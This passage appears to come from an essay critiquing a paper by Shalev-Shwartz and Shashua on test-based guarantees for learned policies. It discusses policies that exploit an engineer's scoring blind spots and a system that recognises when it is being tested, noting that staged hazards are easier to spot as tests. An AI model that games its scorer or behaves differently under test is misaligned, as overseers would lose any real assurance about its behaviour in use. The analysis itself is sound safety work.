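Another open problem they mention is that the generator and the learner may share blind spots. They present held-out requirements as a defence against mistakes in the training requirements. This works if the mistakes differ between requirements, because a policy that exploits one mistake will then fail elsewhere. But if one engineer scores all the code and overlooks a certain kind of bug, a policy that leaves in such bugs will pass both the training and held-out requirements. A situation that the generator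 never proposes, such as a pandemic for the assistant that books restaurants, has probability zero under T. A generator that uses the policy's failures might find more of these gaps, but then T changes with the policy and the theorems no longer apply.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not discuss a system that recognises when people are testing it. Such a system meets the theorems' conditions, because its policy is fixed and the test examples come from D. But as with the 3,000 clean test results earlier, passing the tests gives no bound on its behaviour in real use.

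Developers could avoid this by drawing the examples from records of real use and scoring them afterwards. That is practical for ordinary driving, but much less so for the rare hazards that make separate requirements attractive. If one scene in 100,000 contains an obstacle, collecting 35 examples for that requirement takes about 3.5 million recorded scenes. Developers will usually have to stage such hazards, and staged hazards are easier to recognise as tests.
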